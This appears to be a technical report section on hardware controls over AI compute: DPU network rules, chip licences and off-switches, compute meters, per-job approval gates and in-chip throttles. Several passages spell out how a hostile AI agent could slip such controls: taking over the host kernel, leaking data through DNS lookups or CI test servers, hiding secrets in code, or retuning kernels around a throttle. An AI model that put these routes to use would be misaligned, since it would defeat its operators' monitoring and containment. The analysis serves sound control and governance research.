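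The last kind of attack is the most serious for Vault. If only the inference program may read the weights, an intruder who controls the kernel can issue a read request in that program's name, and Vault would allow it because the request appears to come from the permitted program. NVIDIA says that Vault continues to enforce its rules after the operating system is compromised. This is plausible for a rule that doesn't depend on which program makes the request, such as "nothing on this server may overwrite the weights", but doubtful for a rule that allows one program and refuses another.

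Argus also depends on the settings of the host's IOMMU, which controls which parts of memory the server's devices may access. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* tells administrators to use the host kernel's start-up options either to turn the IOMMU off or to let devices' requests pass through it unchanged. On a rented bare-metal server, the tenant Argus is supposed to monitor controls those options and can probably block Argus by changing one setting and rebooting. This is hard to reconcile with the service guide's statement that Argus doesn't rely on the host's resources.

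The operator would probably notice if Argus were blocked from reading the server's memory, since Argus reports when it can't start or collect data. The operator could then cut off the server's network access, without the host's help, until monitoring resumes. But some tenants have a legitimate reason to block Argus from reading memory. A TEE that protects a whole virtual machine should also hide that machine's kernel from the DPU.

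A safer approach is to base rules on the machine. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a network card with a small, formally verified core that signs and numbers each message. This prevents a compromised machine from forging another machine's messages or sending conflicting versions of its own. TNIC sets no access rules and does not distinguish between programs on the host. If any of the networking or application software is compromised, it treats the whole machine as faulty. An operator can do something similar with a DPU by giving each job its own servers, so that a rule for the server is also a rule for the job. This wastes capacity on small jobs but little on large AI jobs, which usually fill whole servers anyway.

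### SADRA's two checks

Rasifard and colleagues designed SADRA (2026) to distinguish processes without reading the host's records, in clusters where servers use memory or accelerators on other machines. Each program holds a permit, a 256-bit code that names a region of remote memory and the actions allowed there, along with a cryptographic tag that host software can't forge.

When the program sends a request, its server's network card checks the tag, the memory region and the action. It also checks that the request arrived through the hardware queue assigned to the permit's owner. If everything matches, the card replaces the permit with one for the whole server and forwards the request. A second card, beside the remote memory, checks this server-level permit against the current list of permissions.

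The two checks cover each other's weaknesses. The second card can't identify which process on a distant server made a request, because that information would have to come from the server's untrusted software. The first card can't confirm that a permission is still valid, because its list may be out of date. If an owner withdraws a permission that had been passed to another server, the second card blocks all requests that depend on it, even if the first card still lists the permission as valid.

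Rasifard and colleagues built this with programmable chips on three machines and compared it with the same system without the checks. Throughput differed by at most 1% in 94 of 96 configurations and was almost identical under the heaviest load. The average delay increased by less than a microsecond in every case. They also ran a small recommendation model that kept its data tables in remote memory. The checks slowed it by at most 1.8% and did not change its outputs.

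This is good evidence that checks in fixed hardware can add little overhead, though it comes from SADRA's own designers and from a prototype with about a ninth of the speed NVIDIA advertises. The security proofs also do not cover the roughly 20,000 lines of hardware code.

A hardware queue is better evidence of identity than a record in the host's memory, but it still depends partly on the host. Kernel drivers configure the virtual devices behind the queues, and a kernel can normally write to any queue on its own machine. An intruder in the kernel could probably copy a program's permit from memory and submit it through that program's own queue. Rasifard and colleagues report tests of forged, excessive, withdrawn and cross-tenant requests, but not of this attack. The damage would be limited, because the intruder could use only permissions that programs on that server already had.

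### An agent with two allowed destinations

Suppose an operator gives a coding agent its own server and wants it to reach only a code repository and the server that runs its model. The DPU's table could look like this:

| Packet | Action |
|---|---|
| From the agent's server to the model server, port 443 | Pass |
| From the agent's server to the repository, port 443 | Pass, up to 10 Mb/s |
| Replies from either of them | Pass |
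| Anything else | Drop and report |

Even if the agent takes over the host's kernel, these rules prevent it from uploading files to a sharing site, downloading tools from the public internet, scanning neighbouring servers or contacting a copy of itself elsewhere.

The operator should fix the two addresses in advance instead of letting the agent look them up in the domain name system. Otherwise, the agent could hide data in the names it looks up, and the lookup service would pass them on to an outside server. The repository also needs its own address. A public hosting site serves many repositories from the same addresses, so this rule would let an agent with a stolen account send code to any of those repositories.

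The DPU can't inspect what the agent sends to the repository because it doesn't have the keys to the encrypted connection. As NVIDIA says, DOCA Flow can enforce rules on encrypted traffic, but a basic packet rule uses only the unencrypted header.

The rate limit mainly helps protect large files. At 10 Mb/s, a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives the operator time to notice. But a 40-megabyte customer database would take only 32 seconds, and a password fits in a single packet.

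To inspect encrypted traffic, the operator can route the connection through a gateway that decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again. According to NVIDIA, security companies can build such gateways with DOCA Flow. The agent's programs have to accept the gateway as the other end of the connection, and the DPU can block any programs that try to bypass it. But if the agent encrypted a file before sending it, the gateway couldn't read it. The gateway could block everything it can't interpret, though an agent might still hide a short secret in ordinary-looking code.

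Servers that the DPU allows an agent to reach can also act on the agent's behalf. Many repositories automatically test new code on another server. If that server has open internet access, the agent can submit a test that makes the connection its own DPU would have dropped. The agent can likewise reach the internet through a model server with a web-search tool. The operator therefore has to write equally strict rules for every machine that runs the agent's code or carries out its requests.

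### Connections, bandwidth and computation

DPU rules give an operator strong control over which destinations a job can reach and which of the DPU's files the job's server can use, but only partial control over resources. A DPU can cap the bandwidth of the network cards but not of NVLink. In a cluster that shares accelerators over the network, a check like SADRA's could also deny a job access to the accelerators, although SADRA's prototype covered only memory.

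Network and file rules enforced by data processing units (DPUs) place almost no limit on computation. One Vera Rubin rack can perform 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At four bytes per token, the training text comes to about 12 terabytes. Delivering it within the 30 days takes a steady 38 Mb/s, about a twenty-thousandth of the capacity of a single tray's DPU ports. A rate limit would have to be slower than many home internet connections to delay the training. If the tenant had enough local storage, it could load all the text in advance and train without the network.

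According to NVIDIA's release notes, Argus can now collect key GPU metrics without a program on the host. This might help an operator notice a training run, but it wouldn't limit the computation. The operator could still use a DPU rule to keep the finished model from leaving the rack, since the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An operator that trained the model itself could change the rule.

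## Licences and compute allowances built into the chip

A DPU can keep a finished model from leaving a rack, but it can hardly affect training. A cap on computation has to act on the accelerator. The best-known design is offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a signed permission with allowance left. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues set it out in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a working paper for the US research organisation RAND. They were looking for ways to exempt some powerful chips from US export controls by limiting what buyers could do with them. Unlike a rule on a DPU, a licence can bind the operator, because someone else holds the signing key.

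### From request to expiry

"Offline" means that the chip needs no live connection to the licensing authority, which could be a chipmaker or a government. Designs differ in their details. Petrie gives these steps in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025):

1. The chip generates a fresh number, a random value so long that it will practically never repeat, and passes it to the owner.
2. The owner sends the number to the authority, over the internet or on a storage device.
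3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit. The owner can read this key without gaining anything, because it verifies signatures but can't produce them.
5. The chip adds the licensed amount to its allowance, which counts down as the chip works.
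6. At zero, the chip stops until another licence arrives.

The owner cannot use a licence twice, because each request from the chip contains a new number that the old signature does not match. The chip also stops working when its licence runs out, so the authority does not have to send an "off" command, which might not reach a smuggled chip in an unknown place with no connection.

In RAND's version, Ansari reports, an expired chip slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. That would make a small cluster useless, but not necessarily a huge one. If each chip normally does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's H100, then 100,000 expired chips running at 1% of that speed could still perform 10^25 operations in about 290 days. Stopping expired chips completely avoids this problem.

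Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance. The chip stores the highest serial number it has accepted and rejects any that isn't higher. The owner must not be able to rewrite that record, so Petrie suggests storing it in one-time fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. An owner could also save up licences and keep running the chip after the authority stopped issuing them. Including a fresh number from the chip in each request makes stockpiling much harder, because the authority can't sign a reply to a request that the chip hasn't made yet.

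In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers down. This favours the regulator, but operators of large clusters routinely restart machines and would need replacement licences each time.

Licensing works best against theft and resale. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* (Castro, 2024), which criticises the idea, gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. If the authority learned of the sale, it could refuse further licences, and the chips would become useless. But nothing in the six steps reveals where a chip is, so the Indian company could keep requesting licences and forwarding them to the new owner. Petrie proposes random inspections. If inspectors find chips missing, the authority stops licensing them.

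### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors with locked features. Intel says its On Demand service let customers of two generations of Xeon server processors activate a feature with a one-time licence or pay for metered use. The features listed by TechSpot included circuits for moving and analysing data and Intel's SGX, a type of TEE. According to Intel's technical documentation, the hardware could attest to its licence state and meter reading. On Demand therefore had most of the parts that offline licensing needs, and Ansari notes that RAND's paper compared the two.

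Intel has let its pay-as-you-go chip licensing programme lapse. It archived the project's software repository on 10 November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* treats this as the programme's end. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature, which was unpopular with customers.

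This history gives some reason to think the engineering can work, but it also suggests that demand would be weak. Buyers disliked paying to unlock circuits they already owned, and an AI licence would offer them even less unless it opened a market that export controls had closed. On Demand is also weak evidence about security, because the processor worked without the extras and a customer who defeated the lock saved only a fee, whereas someone who defeats an AI licence may gain the use of a whole cluster.

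### Thousands of separate locks

Firmware makes the decision in one place, so an attacker has to defeat only one check, for example by glitching it with a sudden change in voltage. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads the decision over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own random-number generator, signature checker and allowance. It also does a small job essential to the chip, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first bit of its address. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that job, and the computation around it fails.

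An attacker usually needs only one weakness, but to defeat this design they have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working logic beside them. Petrie wants the design to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and considers a state that has the chips even harder to stop.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

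10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors

4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.005, or 0.5%

The share of the chip's area could be somewhat larger, because much of a GPU's transistor count is memory, which packs more tightly than logic. The calculation also leaves out the wiring that carries numbers and licences to and from the blocks. Designers would have to make sure every useful route through the chip passes through several blocks, since a programmer could otherwise write software that avoids them.

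The area figure doesn't reflect how much work it takes to issue the licences. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, the authority has to produce about 230,000 signatures per second. Servers can do that, but the authority would be using its most sensitive key constantly. Reliability could also be a problem, because if each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would lose a block that year.

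Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, because having many copies of one kind doesn't help if they all share a flaw or if someone steals the signing key. One kind would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each fresh number would pick out 50 of them, and a valid licence would have to contain those 50.

All of this is still theoretical. Ansari classes off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms. The chips would then take about four more years to become widespread.

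### What the meter counts

A licence also needs a unit for measuring use. O'Gara and colleagues list many candidates, including running time, energy, memory traffic and arithmetic operations. If a rule sets its limit in FLOP but the chip measures something else, enforcement is only as accurate as the conversion between the two.

The simplest way to limit use is by elapsed time. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can already do, and its sample licence allows 10^15 of them, or about six and a half days at 1.75 GHz. The count rises as fast when a chip is waiting as when it is working, and chips in a large training run spend a fifth or more of each step synchronising. The count also doesn't reflect changes in precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic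 gets up to twice the computation from the same licence.

A regulator can avoid undercounting by assuming the chip always runs at its 8-bit peak. A licence for 1,000 hours would then count as 7.2 × 10^21 operations, which is a valid upper limit but five times what a 16-bit job at 40% of peak would perform in that time.

The second option is to use the performance counters that chips already have for finding bugs and tuning software. According to Ansari, those on the H100 cover operations, instructions, memory accesses, data transfers and power. They show whether the chip is working or idle, but some measure how busy a unit is, not how much arithmetic it completes. If the matrix unit is busy 40% of the time, the reading is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit work. A more serious defect is that users can reset the counters, which would make a licence worthless.

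Dedicated counters would fix both problems. O'Gara and colleagues call them secure meters, and their main requirement is that the owner can't reset them. Suppose one chip spends an hour idle, an hour training in 16-bit and an hour training in 8-bit, each time at 40% of peak while it trains. The three meters would record:

| Meter | Idle | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
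| Existing counter of matrix-unit activity | 0% busy | 40% busy | 40% busy |
| Dedicated operation counter | 0 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^18 |

Even a dedicated counter needs careful rules. If it counts only floating-point operations, it misses integer arithmetic, which can also multiply matrices. If it weights each operation by its number of bits, as US export rules do when they rate chips, an 8-bit run looks half the size of a 16-bit run, even though a model needs about as many operations in either format. A counter also includes wasted work, since developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, and they repeat steps after a crash.

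The count also has to survive a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues point out that flash memory is slow to write and wears out, so a chip can't save every change. They suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor to power one last save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power every 59 minutes and the chip would never record any use.

Petrie's security blocks are dedicated counters of a sort, but each counts only the operations of the logic it controls. A block that routes data counts routing decisions, so someone would still have to work out how many of those correspond to a given number of FLOP.

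### Why an allowance doesn't bound a run

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours

or about 6,900 licences of 1,000 GPU-hours each. The developer can divide those hours among its chips in many ways:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Licences used by each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7 |
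| 6,944 | 42 days | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 7% of one |

No single chip does anything unusual in these cases. In the last one, each chip does less than three days' work, and its meter would read the same if all 100,000 had been running separate small jobs. A finite budget per chip therefore makes a large training run depend on renewal only if the combined budget of all the chips in the cluster is less than the run needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, is too optimistic when it argues that such a budget has this effect on all runs above a certain scale. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP on a million chips, the authority would have to limit each chip to 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours of work.

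The authority can do better by adding up all the licences it issues to one operator. An operator with 500 chips can use at most 4.4 million GPU-hours in a year, so at this speed it can't reach 10^25 FLOP within the year unless it gets chips elsewhere. But the total doesn't distinguish one large run from many small ones. A company that serves a popular chatbot may need far more than 6.9 million GPU-hours a year for inference, and a quota large enough to serve its customers would also allow a large training run. Capping a single run requires chips that report which job they are working on, and a way to combine their counts.

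The size of the allowance also determines how quickly the authority can stop an operator. If 100,000 chips have just received 1,000-hour licences, they can keep running for six weeks and perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations, more than the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. With one-day licences, the figure drops to 3.5 × 10^24. But shorter licences make operators more dependent on the authority, and a broken connection could halt legitimate work. Petrie recommends that licences last for days to leave time to deliver new ones by another route.

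### Making renewal depend on past use

One objection is that a licence, like a power reading, doesn't distinguish good uses from bad. Petrie accepts this for the firmware version, which is meant to switch chips on or off, not to control what they do.

Supporters reply that the authority can look at past use before it renews a licence. Under CNAS's proposal, the authority could withhold an operating licence from an owner who refuses required verification. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining licences with software that records what each chip has run, so that an operator gets new licences only after auditors receive evidence that it followed the rules. Even Castro, who rejects the whole approach, says such a system would make operators report by threatening not to renew their licences.

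This is a good reply, and a trustworthy meter makes it stronger. A record of approved jobs doesn't prove the operator ran nothing else. But if a chip's meter shows 1.4 × 10^21 operations and the recorded jobs account for only 10^21, the auditor knows some work wasn't recorded. Ansari calls this compute accounting. Elapsed time works much less well, because the operator can claim the chip was idle during the missing hours.

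However, the check happens only after an allowance has been used. An operator can follow the rules for a year, break them with its last allowance and accept that it will get no more licences. Renewal therefore limits the damage to one allowance, but if the licences are long, that can be enough for an entire frontier training run. Some rules are also harder to check than others. The evidence can show that a job was an approved training program with approved data, but it can't easily show what customers did with a model's answers.

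### Approving each job in advance

A chip could also require approval for each job before starting it. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) demonstrates a small version of this on a programmable chip that combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator. Software normally starts such an accelerator by writing a series of settings, and the accelerator runs with whatever settings it is given. In WADJET, a separate authority encrypts and authenticates the complete list of settings for one job, together with a sequence number. A gate in front of the accelerator blocks the job until it has verified the whole list and confirmed that the number is newer than any it has accepted. The gate then marks the approval as used and writes the settings itself.

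A "job" here is one matrix multiplication, which takes 12 settings and is much smaller than a training run. A single pass through the language model in the test required 210 jobs. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. It delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds. El-Hadedy also proved the release mechanism correct for all inputs, which is stronger evidence than the test.

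The design is relevant to metering because each approved job includes the sizes of its matrices. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, so the authority could add up the operations before they run, without trusting a counter on the chip. Software can withhold an approved job, so the total would be an upper limit on the operations performed.

Scaling this up would be hard. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10^12 operations. A GPU running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second can do about 360 of these multiplications per second, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 3.6 million approvals per second. An authority would have to approve larger units of work, such as a whole training step. GPUs also receive work through command queues, so they would need a different gate. El-Hadedy describes an earlier design, Graviton, that would check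 groups of commands inside a modified GPU, but its prototype only emulated the GPU changes in software.

WADJET assumes that any ordinary software on the processor may be hostile, including the operating system, so it suits an operator that wants to restrain a tenant or an AI agent. It doesn't bind an owner who can reset or reconfigure the chip, because a reset clears the key and the record of past jobs. El-Hadedy also leaves physical attacks out of scope. The gate doesn't protect the data either. A job specifies the addresses of its inputs and weights, so hostile software could put different numbers there and have the accelerator process them under a valid approval.

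## Slowing chosen workloads inside the chip

A chip can also slow a job without stopping it. NVIDIA tried this in 2021 with a limiter, later branded Lite Hash Rate, that was supposed to halve the speed of cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards without slowing games. In 2026 a group at Princeton designed circuits that could slow language models in a similar way.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than NVIDIA could supply them. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about 50%. The company also had commercial motives, according to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021). It wanted miners to buy a separate line of mining cards at higher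 prices, and to avoid a glut of used gaming cards when the boom ended.

NVIDIA's limiter is a closer precedent for AI governance than most cloud security, because it restricted the hardware's owner and had to keep working on machines in other people's homes or warehouses.

NVIDIA gave few details of how the drivers recognised mining, but Smith points to its unusual use of memory. According to Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, the card tests each guess by reading 64 times from a table of about four gigabytes, and each result determines where it reads next. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the card can mine, and nearly all the reads go to unpredictable places. Games and most other programs use memory differently, and Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

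NVIDIA also tried to stop owners from removing the limiter. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes a company spokesman describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The handshake could confirm that a driver came from NVIDIA, but apparently not that it contained the whole limiter. Within three weeks of the card's launch, NVIDIA released a signed developer driver that lacked part of the limiting code, and the cards accepted it. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that NVIDIA withdrew the driver but could not recall the copies already in circulation.

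In May 2021 NVIDIA began shipping revised cards that wouldn't work with older drivers, and it extended the limiter to three faster models. Outsiders then wore the limiter down in stages:

- In August 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021), new mining software raised the speed of limited cards from 50% of normal to 68–70%.
- In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said it could restore full speed on some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites an outside test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million guesses per second, up from 85–88 million.
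- Soon afterwards NiceHash reached 90% on the two models with the newest version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

NVIDIA removed the limiter in a driver that TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October 2022. Ethereum had stopped using graphics cards a month earlier, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) points out, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

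So the limiter slowed many cards to some degree for over a year. That may have been good enough for NVIDIA, which only needed to make mining on these cards less profitable. The same result would be poor for a rule about dangerous AI, because a developer with a lot at stake may accept high costs. NVIDIA also had an unusually easy target, a single algorithm with a distinctive pattern and little overlap with the uses the company wanted to protect.

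NVIDIA has since sold cards with reduced AI performance. The RTX 5090D, made for China, has the same cores, clock speeds and memory as the ordinary RTX 5090, but its AI throughput is 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025). The published figures describe a fixed cut, not one triggered by a particular job. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays one forum user's claim that the card locks itself about three seconds into certain jobs. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA locked the AI throughput of a later version in firmware.

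### Prefill and decode

The Princeton proposal moves the throttle from the driver into the chip's memory circuits. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and two colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that controls the host's software and can rewrite its own GPU programs, so they give the throttle no software interface. They also want an option between full speed and complete shutdown for when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous.

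The design exploits a difference between two phases of inference. In prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt together and stores intermediate results for later. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and reads the model's weights again for every token. To use the hardware better, a server usually decodes many conversations at once, so each reading of the weights produces one token for each conversation.

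Both phases consist mostly of matrix multiplication. If the GPU processes M tokens together using a K × N matrix of weights, it performs about 2 × M × K × N operations. At two bytes per weight, it reads 2 × K × N bytes of weights, so it performs about M operations for each byte of weights.

In the main tests, M was 4,096 for prefill and 128 for decode. The modelled chip, NVIDIA's A100, can do roughly 200 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. Prefill therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode spends much of its time waiting for data.

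This makes the two phases sensitive to different parts of the memory system. During prefill, many of the GPU's cores reuse the same blocks of data, which they fetch from the L2 cache, a fast store that all the cores share. If the cache shrinks, the cores must repeatedly go back to the slower main memory. But a longer wait for any one block hardly matters, because the GPU has plenty of other work ready. Decode reuses little data from the cache, so a smaller cache barely slows it, but longer waits do slow it because it has too little arithmetic to do in the meantime.

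### Four controls

Ma and Forzani compared a range of possible controls and kept four. They built each from circuits that chip designers already understand, because a GPU maker is more likely to adopt controls that are cheap to design and check.

The cache-size control limits where the cache can put new data. Data from a given address can normally go in any of 16 slots, called ways, and the control masks some of them, leaving as few as two. Intel's server processors use a similar mask to reserve cache space for important programs. Data already in the masked ways stays readable, so the cut takes full effect only once the job has moved on to other data.

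A buffer increases cache latency by holding each request for a set number of extra clock cycles before the cache handles it. A counter limits cache bandwidth by issuing one credit every few cycles, and the cache needs a credit to send a response. A DPU limits data rate on the same principle.

The last control acts on shared memory, a small, fast store inside each core. It has 32 banks, which can normally all serve requests in the same cycle. An extra layer of arbitration puts the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group respond per cycle. With four groups, the core gets an eighth of its normal access rate. Because this control sits inside the core, a chip could in principle slow some cores and not others.

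Ma and Forzani measure the hardware cost in flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. For a chip with 40 cache banks, their formulas give:

cache size: 16 ways × 8 throttle levels × 40 = 5,120

cache latency: (11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680

cache bandwidth: (3 + 1 + 256) × 40 = 10,400

The 256 in the last two lines is the width in bits of the buffer for one request or response, and the smaller numbers are for counters and credits. The paper describes the 5,120 as the number of flip-flops per level, but its formula already covers all eight levels. The shared-memory control needs no additional flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors each, the 26,200 flip-flops would use less than a million of the A100's 54 billion transistors. That leaves out the selection logic and any circuit for checking who ordered the slowdown, but the total would probably still be a tiny share of the chip.

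### What the simulation found

Ma and Forzani ran their tests on Accel-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator, set up to resemble an A100. They used optimised kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) for matrix multiplication and for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. They took the sizes from three open models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

For each control, they reduced the resource in steps to one-eighth of normal, or raised the latency to eight times normal. The table gives the results for the two matrix-multiplication kernels they studied most closely. Performance here is the inverse of running time, so an 80% loss means the kernel takes five times as long.

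| Control at its deepest setting | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Time to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size, one-eighth | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| Cache latency, eightfold | 3% | 80% | Not reported |
| Cache bandwidth, one-eighth | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory access, one-eighth | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

The settings themselves change within one cycle, and the settling time is how long performance takes to reach its new level. Ma and Forzani equate 80,000 cycles with about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, but this is a slip:

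80,000 ÷ (1.41 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 57 microseconds

With the correct figure, the slowest control is almost a thousand times faster than claimed. The other two controls settle within about five microseconds. Checking a cryptographic signature on the order to slow down would probably take longer than changing the settings.

Slowing the chip's clocks also worked. Cutting the on-chip network's clock speed eightfold slowed prefill by 87% and decode by 59%. Ma and Forzani set clock controls aside because they affect too many kinds of work at once. Disabling cores has the same drawback. In a test on six sample programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, it slowed almost everything, while the cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model kernels. The shared-memory control badly slowed one of the six, a physics simulation.

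These results are good evidence that the mechanism works on the kernels tested, but weaker evidence about how it would affect a working AI service. To estimate the effect on complete models, Ma and Forzani added up simulated times for five main operations, and the totals followed the same pattern. But their decode tests used conversations of at most 4,096 tokens. Attention during decode is much less sensitive to cache latency than matrix multiplication is, and it takes longer as a conversation grows. An agent working with 100,000 tokens of context spends far more of its time on attention, so the latency control might slow it by much less than 80%.

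Ma and Forzani also varied the batch size, M, from 128 to 4,096. As M grew, the latency control became less effective and the other three became more effective, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. A provider that decodes a thousand conversations together would therefore be in the range where cache size matters more than latency. To slow a chip reliably, whoever runs the throttle needs several controls and must either know roughly what the chip is doing or apply them all.

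### Using two controls together

Two controls may slow a job by more or less than their separate effects suggest. Ma and Forzani measure this with a score:

score = log[(P_ab × P_base) ÷ (P_a × P_b)]

P_base refers to the job at full speed, P_a and P_b to the job under each control alone, and P_ab to the job under both. The paper defines P as performance but treats a positive score as an amplified slowdown, which is correct only if P stands for running time.

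Suppose a kernel takes 10 milliseconds at full speed and 20 under either control alone. If the two effects multiply, it takes 40 milliseconds under both, and the score is log(40 × 10 ÷ 400) = 0. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the score is log(1.5), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms, which means the controls amplify each other. If it takes 25 milliseconds, the score is about −0.47, because one bottleneck hides most of the delay from the other.

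Most pairs overlapped in this way. The clearest exception in prefill was a smaller cache combined with slower main memory, because a smaller cache sends more requests to the slowed memory. In decode, the controls that amplified each other were two different cuts to main-memory bandwidth. None of the four proposed circuits controls main memory, so a GPU maker would have to add another control to get the amplified effect.

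### Deciding when to slow a chip

The controls distinguish prefill from decode, and language models from some other programs, but not safe use from unsafe use, since both go through the same two phases. NVIDIA's limiter didn't have this problem because it targeted all Ethereum mining, whoever was doing it.

Somebody or something else therefore has to decide when to slow a chip. Ma and Forzani leave that problem to other researchers but mention two possibilities. A detector on the chip could assess the model's behaviour, which would keep the whole process in hardware but depends on progress in understanding what happens inside models. Or a trusted authority could send a signed command, which the chip would verify much as Petrie's off-switch verifies a licence.

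Who can be throttled depends on who holds the signing key. If a cloud company holds it, the company can slow a tenant's model or its own misbehaving agent, even after that agent has taken over the host. The three cache controls would slow the entire GPU, though, so if two tenants were running language models on the same chip, throttling one would slow both.

A government that holds the key could in principle use the throttle to restrict the operator, but the operator could block the commands because they arrive through cables it owns. The signature only prevents the operator from forging them. An expiring licence, such as RAND's, avoids this weakness, so a government that wanted to use the Princeton circuits against an unwilling operator would probably have to make the chip run slowly by default.

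### Making up the lost speed

An agent or a developer could try to rewrite the kernels to suit the throttled chip. Ma and Forzani reply that their test kernels already divide and balance the work to suit the hardware, so after a cut the scarce resource becomes the main bottleneck, leaving little room for improvement. This is plausible, but they don't report any attempt to tune a kernel for the reduced hardware.

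Another NVIDIA product gives some reason for doubt. The CMP 170HX, a mining card, had the same core design as the A100, but NVIDIA had cut its performance in general computing. When Xing ran modified software from the open-source community on the card, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became more than 15 times as fast, and language-model inference at some precisions more than three times as fast. This doesn't refute the Princeton argument, because a cap on the whole cache should be harder to work around. But it shows how much speed people can recover when a restriction leaves them another way to do the same work.

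An agent could also switch to a smaller model that needs less of the restricted resource. Ma and Forzani count this as a success, because a weaker model should be less dangerous. Whether it is less dangerous depends on the task, since a small model may be quite capable of copying files or sending fraudulent messages.

The simplest way to get around a throttle is to use more chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 10,000 chips need about 29 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If a throttle makes every chip five times slower, the same run takes about 145 days, but 50,000 throttled chips could finish it in 29 days, ignoring the extra communication. This assumes that the throttle works on training, which the Princeton group didn't test. The cache-size control would probably slow training, which processes many tokens together, as prefill does. In terms of C = N × r × u × t, a throttle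 lowers u, the share of peak speed that the job achieves, but it doesn't cap total compute (C) because the operator can still raise the number of chips (N) or the running time (t).

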